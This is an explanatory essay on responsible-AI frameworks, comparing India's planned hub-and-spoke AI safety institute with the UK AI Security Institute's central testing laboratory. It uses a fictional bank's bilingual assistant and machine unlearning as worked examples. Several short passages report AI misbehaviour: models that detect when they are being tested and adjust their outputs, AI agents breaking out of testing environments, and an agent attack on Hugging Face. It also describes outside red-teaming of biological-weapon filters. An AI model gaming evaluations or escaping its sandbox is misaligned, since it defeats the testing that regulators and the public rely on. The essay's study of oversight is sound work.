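# Responsible AI frameworks in practice: how governments, companies and universities share the work, and the hub-and-spoke model of AI safety institutes

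## How a principle becomes a working safeguard, and who does which part

Responsible AI is the aim of building and using artificial intelligence so that it is fair, safe, transparent and accountable. According to Tollon and Vallor (2025), in *The Responsible AI Ecosystem*, AI companies and large consulting firms began using the label for their research in 2017. Governments, academics and campaigners have since adopted it for their own purposes.

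The aim usually takes the form of a list of principles. *Responsible AI* (2026) counts more than 160 such lists proposed by governments, industry bodies and universities. They tend to share five themes: doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy, justice and "explicability", which roughly means that people can understand how a system works and who is responsible for it.

A framework is a document that turns principles into roles, steps and checks an organisation can follow. A guardrail is a working safeguard on an actual system, such as a filter on a model's inputs and outputs, a score the model has to reach before release, or a person who reviews its decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates content filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, though some attacks get past them. It also notes that there is little evidence on how well safeguards perform across the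 many real uses of AI.

### The gap, and whether it is one

Researchers have complained for years that lists of principles have little effect. Schiff, Rakova and colleagues (2020), in *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI*, offered five explanations for the "principles-to-practices gap", ranging from a divide between disciplines to an overabundance of tools. Sadek, Kallina and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of responsible AI in practice*, started from 466 search results and identified the five most common problems. Principles are too abstract, they conflict with one another and with business goals, and few come with a way to measure success. The work of building an AI system is divided among many people, and nobody inside the company has the job of pushing for the principles. Sadek and colleagues also cite a 2018 experiment by McNamara and colleagues, which found that reading a code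 of ethics made virtually no difference to how professional software engineers and computer science students made eleven ethical decisions.

The gap between principles and practice isn't unique to AI. Ruster (2025), in *Responsible AI Practices*, cites a study of America's thousand largest companies as of 1994. Most had adopted ethics codes, which are easy to adopt, but how far they acted on them varied so much that the codes were largely symbolic. Engineers face a more specific version of the problem, which *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) calls the "Policy-to-Code Gap". Many methods still depend on a person reading a broad principle and encoding it by hand as a rule or a threshold, and two people can read the same principle differently. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviews half a decade of studies that asked practitioners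 about these problems.

Ruster and Davis (2025) argue in *The Gaps that Never Were* that "gap" is the wrong metaphor for how principles relate to practices. At the three startups where they did fieldwork, the two were intertwined, and values shifted with circumstances. The metaphor implies that principles and practices are separate, that work runs only from the first to the second, and that neither changes along the way.

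Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, push this further. They interviewed fourteen people who design or govern AI systems for fighting human trafficking. It is a well-chosen field, because the usual explanation for missing ethics is commercial pressure, and most people in this field share a commitment to the cause. Concerns got lost anyway, at four different moments:

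- *Perception.* Nobody sees the problem. One interviewee links visa, travel and financial records to find hidden victims. Asked about racial profiling, the interviewee had almost nothing to say.
- *Judgement.* People see the problem and something else outweighs it, as when an investigator puts detection ahead of privacy.
- *Action.* People care but lack the money or mandate to act, or they hand the matter on. One developer held that ethics belongs to whoever applies the technology.
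- *Materialisation.* The concern gets into the design, and then someone narrows it or shelves the tool, or the staff who maintained it leave.

In one successful case, the team behind a support chatbot assumed that an abuser might be looking over the user's shoulder. So the chatbot has no accounts, doesn't collect IP addresses, resets after two hours of inactivity and has a quick-exit button.

The objection is strong when applied to the early decisions, because somebody has to decide what counts as a harm before anyone can set a limit on it, and the people who decide often take the question for a technical one. It is a much weaker reason to stop asking for results. Do-Ngoc and Carmel worked from people's accounts of their own work and did not observe systems in use, and they state that their study does not assess performance or downstream effects. Even when a team works out its responsibilities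 as it goes along, someone can still check whether the resulting system treats people well.

### Six links, and a bank that does not exist

Take an invented example. A bank runs an AI assistant that answers customers' questions in English and Hindi. Six links connect the bank's good intentions to what its customers get:

1. *Principle.* The assistant should treat customers fairly whichever language they use.
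2. *Testable requirement.* Its error rate in Hindi must not be more than 2 percentage points above its error rate in English.
3. *Test.* Someone puts 1,000 questions to the assistant in each language and marks the answers.
4. *Finding.* It gets 7% wrong in Hindi and 4% wrong in English.
5. *Fix or release decision.* Someone with power over the assistant changes it, holds back the Hindi version, or releases it as it stands and answers for that.
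6. *Measured deployed behaviour.* After release, someone marks a sample of real conversations in both languages and checks the difference again.

The difference in the test is 3 points and the limit is 2, so it looks as if the assistant has failed. But another 1,000 questions would have given somewhat different percentages, and the finding has to allow for that. The standard error, which measures how far the difference would typically wander from one sample to the next, is

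√(0.07 × 0.93 / 1,000 + 0.04 × 0.96 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0102,

or about 1 percentage point. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, which gives a range of about 1.0 to 5.0 points. The limit of 2 sits inside that range, so this test cannot settle whether the assistant breaks it. With 5,000 questions per language and the same percentages, the interval shrinks to about 2.1 to 3.9. Now all of it lies above 2, and the assistant has failed. (The crossover comes at around 4,000 questions per language.) The price of an answer is 8,000 more questions for somebody to write and mark.

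The first test should therefore be reported as "cannot tell", and whoever wrote the requirement needs to have decided beforehand what happens in that case. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that insufficient evidence should be a valid outcome of an evaluation, because otherwise a company could game the assessment by withholding information. They are writing about missing documents, but small samples raise the same problem, because if "cannot tell" counts as a pass, the bank does best by testing as little as possible.

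More questions do not help if the marking is bad. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviews the joint tests run by government institutes from several countries. In the July 2025 round, on AI agents, automated marking was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. If the bank used a second AI model to mark the answers, some of those 3 points could come from marking errors, which the interval does not account for. People who read Hindi would have to check at least some of the answers.

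The bank could set the limit itself, but an enforceable limit would more plausibly come from a financial supervisor. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that companies mostly check themselves, and that independent checks, where they exist, are mostly in financial supervision and data protection. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates, for example, requires qualified external parties to review the cybersecurity of outside AI providers every year. University linguists could build the test set with call-centre staff, who know what customers ask. The bank, a testing firm or a government institute could run the test. Only the bank and the company that developed the model can fix the problem. The bank can start sending Hindi questions about loans to human staff, and the developer can improve the model's Hindi if needed.

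Much of what "fairness" means is lost between the first link and the second. The requirement doesn't cover Tamil, or whether the Hindi errors cost customers more money than the English ones. The University of Helsinki's *The Narrowing of Values* concedes that some narrowing of this kind is inevitable, and suggests asking how reversible it is and how well it responds to complaints from outsiders. For the bank, that means a Tamil speaker with a complaint should be able to get the requirement changed.

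### Why the last two links count for more

Links one to four can all work perfectly without changing the assistant. A published policy is evidence of what an organisation intends, or wants others to think it intends, and a completed test is evidence that someone looked for problems. Only a fix, a delay or a refusal to release is evidence that the test changed anything, and even then the fix may not have worked.

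Test results also predict real-world performance poorly. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a 2026 guest post on the OECD's AI site, attributes this to inflated scores and to differences between test conditions and real ones. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, with accuracy reaching 80%, and adjust their outputs, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). Kalkar and colleagues want each finding to apply only to the version, setting and users that the evaluators examined, since a one-off check becomes outdated as the system changes. They propose that the company document its corrective action and that the evaluator then retest the system, checking also whether the fix has broken anything else. The bank would need this retest because its requirement concerns the difference between two error rates, and an update could meet it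 by making the English answers worse.

The last link, evidence of what happens in real use, is the hardest to get. It would come from the organisations that deploy AI, but Kalkar and colleagues point out that often nobody collects it. The evidence also needs careful interpretation. For example, Hindi-speaking customers may ask harder questions than English-speaking ones, or give up and switch to English, and a raw comparison of complaints would miss both.

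### What each sector brings, and what it lacks

Governments can make a requirement binding and bring competitors and critics together, but they tend to lack people who know how to write the requirement. According to *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), which promotes a method for filling this gap, regulators can mandate evaluation but rarely have the expertise to design its criteria. AI companies also pay far better than governments do. A government can also change its mind about what its testers should examine.

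Companies control their AI systems, so nobody else can retrain a model or hold back a product without a law or court order. But a company that evaluates its own product has the same conflict of interest as a firm that audits its own accounts. Bringing in outsiders only partly helps because, as Kalkar and colleagues describe, the companies that build the most advanced models largely decide what outsiders assess, who does it, who pays and what the public gets to read.

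"Companies" also covers both developers and deployers. The developer knows how the model works, the deployer knows what happens to customers, and neither has the other's information. *What will it take for AI to be used responsibly?* (Alayande and Hampton, 2023) recounts an example from Michigan, where an automated system wrongly flagged more than 40,000 people for fraud between 2013 and 2015. The state's unemployment insurance agency relied on an outside developer, FAST Enterprises, for data about the system. When state auditors asked for that data, the agency failed to produce it in credible, complete or timely form, which impeded the audits that followed.

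Universities cannot order anyone to fix a problem, but they have evaluation methods and are free to publish bad news in a way that a vendor's own staff are not. How free they are depends on who supplies their resources. Adan and colleagues distinguish control over an evaluation's design from control over the computing power, funding and model access it needs. They examined twelve evaluation projects concerned with Africa, many of them academic, and found that control over design alone never brought more than partial independence. They acknowledge that the sample is small and that this result follows partly from their definitions. Still, all twelve projects relied on time-limited resources, and one tested OpenAI's models using free credits from OpenAI. None of the five projects that measured models' capabilities documented access to a model before its release, so their evidence came too late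 to inform the release decision.

### Four ways to organise an AI safety institute

Since 2023 governments have tried to combine these strengths in AI safety institutes, which are government-backed technical organisations that test AI systems, research their risks and pass what they learn between government, industry and academia. They usually have no power to regulate, and they do not certify systems as safe (Kore and Dhawan, 2025, *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*). Eleven jurisdictions now have an institute or something similar, but the form varies. By mid-2024, one sat inside a standards agency, another was an existing university centre with a new title, and the European Union's was an office with legal powers (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024, *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*).

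AI safety institutes combine four basic ways of dividing the work. A central laboratory hires its own experts and runs its own tests. Its methods are consistent, but it can test only as much as its staff and its access to models allow. In a hub-and-spoke arrangement, a central body sets the agenda and assigns work to partner institutions, so a country can draw on expertise spread across its universities. Members of a consortium contribute by agreement rather than by assignment, so work that no member wants may not get done. A broker introduces organisations that deploy AI to organisations that test it, but does no testing itself.

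The invented bank would have a different experience with each. A laboratory's staff would write the Hindi questions and run them, if someone gave them access. A hub might ask one university to write the questions and another partner to run them. A consortium would more likely publish a method for comparing languages and hope that a bank used it. A broker would find the bank a testing firm. Only the broker starts with the bank already involved. The bank can fix a problem, but it also has the most to lose from a bad result.

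A lot depends on what a hub's spokes get to do. The closest record of this is the joint tests that Adan and colleagues studied, although the participants were national institutes rather than one country's universities. In every round, the institutes that led the exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya's institute moved up from marking answers in Kiswahili to writing new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and its staff are co-authors of the results, but there is no record of it running a model. There is no record of Canada's institute running one either, so national wealth does not explain the pattern. The documents don't show whether either country chose its role. A partner in this role contributes real expertise but cannot repeat the test by itself when the model changes.

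## India: a safety institute planned as a hub with partner institutions

India's government announced its AI safety institute as a hub with spokes. On 30 January 2025 Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology, said that the country would set up an IndiaAI Safety Institute to do research on Indian data and for Indian social and linguistic conditions. Universities, research organisations and private companies would join a central hub and take on projects, according to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025). The institute was to begin within the IndiaAI Mission, a national programme to build up the country's AI industry. IndiaAI, a division of Vaishnaw's ministry, runs the Mission.

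By early December 2026, the Mission had published a design for the institute and funded thirteen research projects on safe AI, but the institute did not yet seem to formally exist. India is therefore a useful example of how a government might divide this kind of work, but it offers little evidence of results.

### The call for partners

IndiaAI described the design most clearly in the call for partners it published on 9 May 2025. Each partner would set up an "IndiaAI Safety Institute Cell" within its own organisation. The hub would divide the work among the cells, mainly according to each partner's expertise and the areas in which it had offered to help. The grant-listing site fundsforNGOs also includes the partner's detailed proposal among the criteria. The cells would serve as the institute's "decentralised capacity" and do the technical work the hub assigned, which the hub could change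 as AI changed.

The institute's mandate was to develop Indian tools, benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems) and measurement systems for reducing AI risks. It would also write frameworks and guidelines suited to India, run training programmes, and prepare the country for the next generation of AI. The mandate did not include testing companies' models before release.

Almost any organisation could apply if it had technical expertise in AI, suitable infrastructure and no legal bar. IndiaAI invited the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs), the country's best-known engineering universities, along with state universities, private colleges with AI programmes, government agencies, trusts, companies and startups. Each applicant could submit one proposal, and IndiaAI encouraged joint applications if the partners made clear who would do what. It extended the deadline from 9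 June 2025 to 9 July.

The funding would be a grant-in-aid, which is public money that the recipient must spend on a stated purpose and account for. The call gives no amount or duration and refers applicants to separate terms and conditions. The duration matters more for a cell than for an ordinary research project, which can end with a paper. A cell that tests a chatbot has to test it again whenever the model changes, so it needs long-term staff, and a university will hesitate to hire them on a two-year grant.

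IndiaAI does not appear to have announced any partners. It may have chosen some privately, but the institute's later history makes that less likely.

### Whether the institute exists

India joined a ministerial statement on AI safety at the Seoul summit in May 2024, which Mohanty and Bharadwaj took as a sign of political willingness to create a national institute. Late that year the government consulted companies, academics, civil society groups and international bodies about the institute's framework, scope and operating model, as it told the upper house of parliament in December (Rajya Sabha (2024)). Vaishnaw announced the institute in January 2025. The wider Mission began in March 2024, a date some accounts mistakenly give for the institute. The Mission has a budget of about 104 billion rupees (10,371 crore) over five years, according to Ease My Prep's *Safe & Trusted AI Pillar under IndiaAI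 Mission Strengthens Citizen Trust* (2026), a summary of an official release.

After the announcement, official descriptions of the institute disagree about whether anyone has set it up:

- *May 2025.* The call for partners states that the institute "has been established". Two months later, Storyboard18's *IndiaAI Mission adds over 34,000 GPUs, backs 500+ proposals for foundation models* describes the same call as a step towards setting it up.
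- *November 2025.* A government committee publishes the *India AI Governance Guidelines* and calls the institute "recently established".
- *February 2026.* An explainer from the government's press office, the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), lists it among new institutions that the committee recommends establishing.
- *October 2026.* Sudeep Shrivastava, the Mission's chief operating officer, says that the Mission intends to fund more safety projects after the institute's formal constitution. Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026) reported the remark on 7 October.

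A week before Shrivastava spoke, the Hindustan Times opinion piece *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) warned that if India waited, others would define AI safety for the developing world. The official release of 27 July that Ease My Prep summarises had credited the Mission's safety work with strengthening citizens' trust.

Most likely, some officials work under the institute's name inside the Mission, and no separate body exists with its own head, staff and budget. That arrangement is enough for a government to fund research and send people to international meetings. But a hub also has to assign work to its partners, check it and answer for it, so the partners need to know who makes up the hub.

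### Who would do what

The governance guidelines place the institute in a larger scheme. A committee chaired by Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at IIT Madras, wrote them, drawing on more than 2,500 public submissions about an earlier draft. It recommended seven principles, or "sutras", adapted from a report on AI in finance for India's central bank. They include fairness, accountability, safety and "Innovation over Restraint", which puts responsible innovation ahead of caution when all else is equal. The committee saw no need for a separate AI law at that stage because existing laws on data protection, consumer protection and crime cover many of the risks.

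It proposed the following division of labour:

| Who | Main job | Power over an AI product |
|---|---|---|
| AI Governance Group | Coordinates policy across ministries and regulators, with the government's Principal Scientific Adviser as chair | Can issue guidelines |
| Technology and Policy Expert Committee | Advises the Group on new capabilities, risks and gaps in the law | None |
| AI Safety Institute | Tests systems, researches risks, drafts standards and test methods, advises regulators and companies | None |
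| Sector regulators, such as the Reserve Bank of India | Write and enforce rules in their own fields, supervise companies and handle complaints | Whatever the law in their field allows |
| Companies | Obey existing law, adopt voluntary measures, publish reports on risks and deal with complaints | Full control of their own products |

The invented bank with the Hindi-speaking assistant fits this scheme well. Fairness is one of the sutras. The institute could draft a method for comparing error rates, a cell at a university could run the test, and the Reserve Bank could set the limit and enforce it, while the bank would have to fix the assistant.

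The process is weakest where the cell hands its findings to the Reserve Bank. Under the guidelines, the institute gives regulators technical guidance and briefs the expert committee and the Governance Group, where the Reserve Bank would probably have a seat, so the findings would reach it. But the committee did not propose requiring regulators to respond to findings or setting a deadline for a response, so a regulator could learn that the assistant fails in Hindi and do nothing.

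For companies, the committee relied mostly on voluntary measures, such as codes of practice and self-certification, and it suggested four incentives to adopt them:

- access to regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials where a regulator relaxes some rules
- public recognition through certificates, ratings or government endorsement
- technical help, including toolkits that make the measures cheaper to adopt
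- venture capital for companies that take a responsible approach.

The sandbox is the most promising of these, because the regulator has something the company wants and can demand evidence in exchange. The committee proposes publishing what was tested in each sandbox trial, which guardrails were applied and which risks were observed. Toolkits make testing cheaper but give a company no reason to act on a bad result. A certificate could do some good if it depended on how a product behaves rather than on paperwork, which a company could produce without improving the product.

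The committee also recommended a national database of AI incidents, to be operational in the medium term, where organisations could report harm without the threat of penalties. This part of the scheme comes closest to measuring how deployed systems behave, and it would catch some failures that no tester thought of. However, the reports would not give an error rate, because many customers who get a wrong answer never find out, and fifty complaints about Hindi answers could come from a thousand conversations or from ten million.

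### A turn towards regulation

The voluntary approach has lost some of its official support since then. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the ministry still preferred to rely on existing laws as far as possible. In a February 2026 explainer, the Press Information Bureau conceded that voluntary frameworks lack legal enforceability and that it is unclear how developers, deployers and users should share liability. On 9 July 2026 the ministry's most senior civil servant, S. Krishnan, said it would begin discussions with interested groups and start drafting AI regulation.

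That summer, several incidents in which AI agents broke out of their testing environments added to the pressure. Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) described a renewed debate about binding oversight and independent testing, in which the chair of the guidelines committee took part. In *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, Ravindran and Joshi (2026) argued that India needs independent checks on AI systems and tiered rules on access to them. Their proposal is consistent with the guidelines, which allowed for making voluntary measures mandatory as the industry matured, but its emphasis is very different from "Innovation over Restraint".

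On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month, focusing on safety and particularly on deepfakes. Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) also reports that he wanted industry to take primary responsibility for the risks and called for a "techno-legal solution", the government's term for building legal requirements into the technology.

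The month passed without a consultation paper. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry (MeitY) attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models. This is a fair reason for a short delay, since there is little point in consulting the public on rules for outdated models. But it is a weak reason for a long delay, because advanced models will keep developing and a consultation paper is supposed to ask questions rather than settle them.

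A law could require somebody to act on the institute's test results, which the guidelines do not. The tests would then have to meet a higher standard, because a company that faces a penalty will challenge the sample size, the marking and the choice of questions, and whoever ran the test will have to defend them.

### The thirteen projects

The thirteen projects that Shrivastava counted come from two competitions. IndiaAI picked eight winners in the first, in October 2024, before Vaishnaw had announced an institute. NDTV listed their themes:

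- machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular data from a trained model
- synthetic data generation
- reducing bias
- ethical frameworks
- privacy-enhancing tools
- explainable AI
- governance testing
- tools for auditing algorithms.

The winners include IIT Jodhpur, IIT Roorkee, the National Institute of Technology in Raipur, and the Defence Institute of Advanced Technology in Pune, which partnered with a company, Mindgraph Technology.

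The second competition, open by the end of January 2025, covered watermarking and labelling of AI-generated content, ethical frameworks, risk assessment, stress-testing tools and deepfake detection. More than 400 universities, startups, research organisations and civil society groups sent proposals, and IndiaAI announced five winners on 7 October 2025, as ETV Bharat (2025) reported. The winning projects deal with real-time deepfake detection, forensic analysis, tools for evaluating generative AI, and bias in AI models.

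IndiaAI selected these projects through a competition, in which it named themes, researchers submitted proposals, and it picked the ones it liked best. The cells in the May 2025 call would work differently, because the hub would decide what needs doing and assign it to them. The projects are easy to mistake for the hub's spokes because the January 2025 announcement described partners who would take up projects under the same part of the Mission. The thirteen projects are evidence that the Mission can run a grant programme, but not much evidence that it can run a hub.

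There is also little sign so far that anyone outside the projects uses their results. In November 2025 the governance committee still listed putting such tools into operation as a short-term task. Eleven months later, Shrivastava described the thirteen projects as "in place". The pace of research explains some of this, since the older projects had been running for about two years and the newer ones for one. Still, adoption would leave traces, and no case has come to light of a regulator requiring one of the tools, a company reporting a result from one, or a product changing because of one.

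### What adoption would take: machine unlearning

The Press Information Bureau (2025) lists machine unlearning at IIT Jodhpur first among the eight original projects. The project is a good example of how much has to happen before a research result changes a product, whichever method the team develops.

Suppose the invented bank trained its assistant on past customer conversations, and one customer asks the bank to delete theirs. The bank can easily delete the conversation from its database, but removing its influence from the model is harder. The conversation helped set the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its answers, and deleting the record doesn't change them. In a bad case, the assistant could repeat part of the conversation to a stranger.

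To define success, researchers compare the model with one that never saw the data. Let D be all the training data, F the part to forget, and A(D) the model that results from running the training procedure A on D. The unlearning procedure U starts with the trained model and should satisfy

U(A(D), F) ≈ A(D without F).

Training is partly random, so the same data can produce slightly different models. The sign ≈ therefore means that the two sides produce nearly the same range of models with nearly the same probabilities.

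The bank could meet this definition exactly by deleting the conversation and training the model again from scratch, but then every request would cost as much as building the assistant. A cheaper exact method is to split the data into, say, 20 parts, train a separate model on each, and combine their answers. To forget one conversation, the bank retrains one model out of 20, at about 5% of the full cost. The saving shrinks when requests arrive together. If ten customers' conversations fall into the parts at random, the number of models to retrain is on average

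20 × (1 − 0.95¹⁰) ≈ 8,

and with a hundred customers it is 19.9, which is practically all of them. Splitting the data also tends to make the answers worse, because each model learns from less.

For large language models, researchers therefore mostly use approximate methods, which adjust the existing parameters. They might train the model to get worse at predicting the deleted conversations while keeping its performance on everything else. This takes much less computation, but someone then has to check whether the deleted conversations still influence the model.

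To check whether the unlearning worked, a tester can mix 1,000 deleted conversations with 1,000 similar ones that the model was never trained on, then try to tell from the model's behaviour which are which. Models often predict text more confidently if they were trained on it. If the unlearning worked, the tester can only guess and will be right about half the time. If the tester gets 1,120 out of 2,000 right, or 56%, traces of the conversations remain, because the standard error for pure guessing is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 2,000) ≈ 0.011 and 56% is more than five standard errors above chance. A score of 50% would be less conclusive, since a more skilled tester might still find traces. The bank must also check that the assistant still answers everyone else's questions properly, because a model that had forgotten everything would pass the first check.

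A university can invent the method, design the check and try both on models whose parameters are public. Only the bank or the model's developer can run the procedure on the bank's assistant, because only they can change its parameters. Even if the work in Jodhpur succeeds completely, a regulator would still have to decide when forgetting is compulsory and which score is good enough. India passed a data protection law in 2023, but the governance committee listed several open questions about how it applies to AI training, including whether its limits on what companies may use data for are compatible with how modern AI systems work.

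### The case for spokes

The best argument for India's design is that AI assistants need testing in many languages. India's constitution lists 22 languages. Testing one assistant with 5,000 questions in each, enough to settle the bank's case, would produce 110,000 answers. People would have to mark many of these because automatic marking is unreliable in some Indian languages, and much of the work would have to be repeated when the developer updates the model. India's universities already employ speakers of these languages, whereas a central laboratory would have to recruit them.

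Partner institutions also have knowledge of particular sectors. Staff at a medical college know which wrong answers about medicines are dangerous, and staff at an agricultural university know what farmers ask before sowing. A small central team in Delhi could commission this expertise but could hardly employ specialists in every sector.

Spokes also cost little at first, because the call asked for partners that already had the necessary infrastructure, so the government would mostly pay for the additional work. The Mission can also offer them computing power. It had made more than 38,000 graphics processors available at subsidised rates by August 2025, and the governance committee pointed out that safety tests need such access. The more than 400 proposals for five grants suggest that many organisations would like to take part, although the number partly reflects demand for funding.

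Mayank Vatsa, an AI researcher and senior professor at IIT Jodhpur, said in October 2026 that India "has not been able to produce a single AI safety benchmark till date", and that none of the scientific models use benchmarks developed independently in India. Business Standard printed this alongside Shrivastava's remarks, and its report includes no official reply. Whether the claim is true depends on what counts as a safety benchmark, since a test for caste bias, for example, might or might not qualify. But benchmarks appear in the first item of the institute's mandate, and Vatsa's university holds one of the Mission's grants.

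It could also be an argument for finally building the hub. A good benchmark is expensive and dull to maintain. Somebody has to write questions in many languages, have them checked, keep some secret so that developers can't train on them, and replace them when they become too easy. Researchers who choose their own topics have little reason to do this for years. A hub could assign this work if it also paid for it.

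### The case against

Running spokes takes more central staff than it seems. Suppose the cell that marks Tamil answers is a little stricter than the cell that marks Marathi ones, and counts two more answers in every hundred as wrong. That difference comes from the marking, not the assistant, yet it is as large as the bank's entire limit. The hub can measure how strict each cell is by having bilingual staff in every cell mark the same few hundred English answers. But central staff then have to prepare those answers, follow up with the cells and correct the results. The governance committee recommended a dedicated secretariat and "adequate resources" for the institute, which suggests that it lacked both.

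The arrangement has also been slow. After opening its second competition, IndiaAI took more than eight months to select five winners. Fifteen months passed between the deadline for partners and Shrivastava's remark about the institute's formal constitution. In the same speech, Shrivastava said that in AI "things are changing on a week-to-week basis". Spokes need not be slow, since a hub with standing agreements could send a cell a new model within days. India would need to sign those agreements first, and holding a grant competition for every new task would bring back the delays.

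Dividing the work among partners can also make it unclear who is responsible for a finding. For example, a university cell might find that a popular chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in Bengali. Its researchers want to publish, but the hub wants to speak to the company first, and the health authorities have not requested anything. The finding presumably belongs to the hub, since the call describes the cells as the institute's own capacity, but the university employs the researchers. Each partner's agreement would have to state who may publish, how long the company has to respond, and which regulator receives the result. A central laboratory would face some of the same questions, but would not have to settle them separately with each partner.

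Conflicts of interest are probably the most serious objection that India could resolve on its own. None of the call's three conditions (expertise, infrastructure and no legal bar) would prevent a company that sells AI systems from running a cell that tests them. Companies have knowledge that universities lack, and shutting them out would lose it. A simple rule could let them build tools and supply data but bar them from evaluating their own products or their competitors'.

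The hub also has a conflict of interest, because the Mission that houses the institute funds India's own AI models. In its first phase, the Mission supported four startups, covering up to 25% of their computing costs, with 60% of the support in the form of equity. By July 2026 it had identified 20 proposals for Indian models. A cell that found a serious fault in one of these models would be reporting it to an organisation that has a stake in the model, funds the cell and decides what the cell works on next. Making the institute separate, with its own budget, would reduce this problem. The obvious time to do so is when the institute is formally constituted, a step that has long been delayed.

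India's lack of access to the most advanced models, which foreign companies develop, is harder to fix. Cells can test a public chatbot in Bengali as ordinary customers do, and they can work on deepfake detectors without any company's permission. This may be enough for many of the harms Indians are likely to face. But when calling for proper regulation and guardrails, Shrivastava cited Anthropic's restricted model Mythos and the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. Of the thirteen projects, only the tools for evaluating generative AI are even close to addressing such risks. To test a model like Mythos before its release, a cell would need the developer to grant access, and the guidelines give neither the cell nor the hub any power to require it.

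## The United Kingdom: a central testing laboratory that depends on companies' consent

The UK AI Security Institute already has the access that India's cells would have to ask for. Its staff test the most advanced American models, often before release and sometimes with the safety filters switched off. No British law entitles them to do so, so the testing depends on the companies' consent, which any of them could withdraw.

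The British government founded the institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. It is a central laboratory whose work has led to some of the best public evidence that outside testing gets AI companies to fix problems, although most of that evidence comes from the companies.

### A laboratory inside a ministry

The AI Security Institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so ministers control its budget and remit. By September 2026 the government had a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, but the institute's website still names DSIT. The institute has more than 100 technical staff, up from just over 30 in May 2024, including former senior employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

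DSIT (2026) set aside £240 million for the institute in its research budget for the four years to March 2030, an average of £60 million a year. In October 2026 the Chancellor added £120 million for testing new systems and developing technical standards (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

The institute has tested more than 30 models. The *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists the main subjects of these tests: cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards, and influence on people. The institute chose these subjects mostly because they affect national security and public safety, and they don't include the invented bank's trouble with Hindi.

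The bank could still use Inspect, the institute's free toolkit for writing and running tests of AI models, which has been public since April 2024. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States. With Inspect, the bank could automatically put 5,000 questions in each language to its assistant, but it would have to write the questions and find people to check the marking.

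The institute also funds outside researchers. *Updates on AISI's work*, the AI Security Institute's running list of its publications, records a 2024 call for grants of up to £200,000 each, which 20 applicants won. A later programme, the Alignment Project, funds research on making AI systems do what people intend. It took on its first 60 projects in February 2026, when the institute and its partners had put up £27 million. Both programmes award money by competition, as India did for its thirteen projects. But the institute's own staff do the core testing, so a late research project does not delay a test.

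Funding alone does not give the institute access to companies' models. DSIT reports agreements with the major developers of frontier models, the most advanced ones. In late 2024 the institute and its American counterpart jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The institute has since expanded its partnership with Google DeepMind and begun one with Microsoft.

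The UK's testing laboratory doesn't need anyone's consent to test open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to download. In 2026 it found that two of these, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. But a developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already copied, so testers can do little about the problems they find in it. A closed model's developer can fix such problems, though it can also refuse testers access.

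### How a finding becomes a fix

Suppose a developer is about to release a model and has built a filter to stop it from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The companies and the institute have described their work together in enough detail to show roughly how a finding travels:

1. *Access.* The developer gives the institute an early version of the model and the filter. It may add a version without the filter, so that testers can see separately what the model can do and what the filter stops.
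2. *Test.* Specialists try to get dangerous help out of the model.
3. *Private report.* They send the developer enough detail to reproduce each weakness, and keep that detail out of public reports.
4. *Fix.* The developer retrains the filter, changes the product, enforces its rules more strictly, or accepts the risk.
5. *Retest.* The testers try again, if the developer gives them the new version.
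6. *Release.* The developer decides whether and when to release the model.

The institute controls the testing and the report. The developer controls everything else.

In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic described fixes that came out of this process. OpenAI's account, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems*, covers British tests of the biological safeguards in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. Some led to engineering changes, others to stricter policy enforcement or retrained filters. The American institute, CAISI, also found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day.

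Anthropic's account, *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, describes giving both institutions successive versions of the filters for its Claude models. One weakness was serious enough that Anthropic restructured the safeguard instead of fixing only that weakness.

This is much better evidence than a published policy. The companies name the products and describe what they changed, and some of the changes were expensive. But each company chose what to include. Neither says how many weaknesses it left unfixed or describes a release that it postponed. Some of these omissions are justified, because a public list of unfixed weaknesses would help attackers, but the same omissions would also hide it if a company ignored half of the reports.

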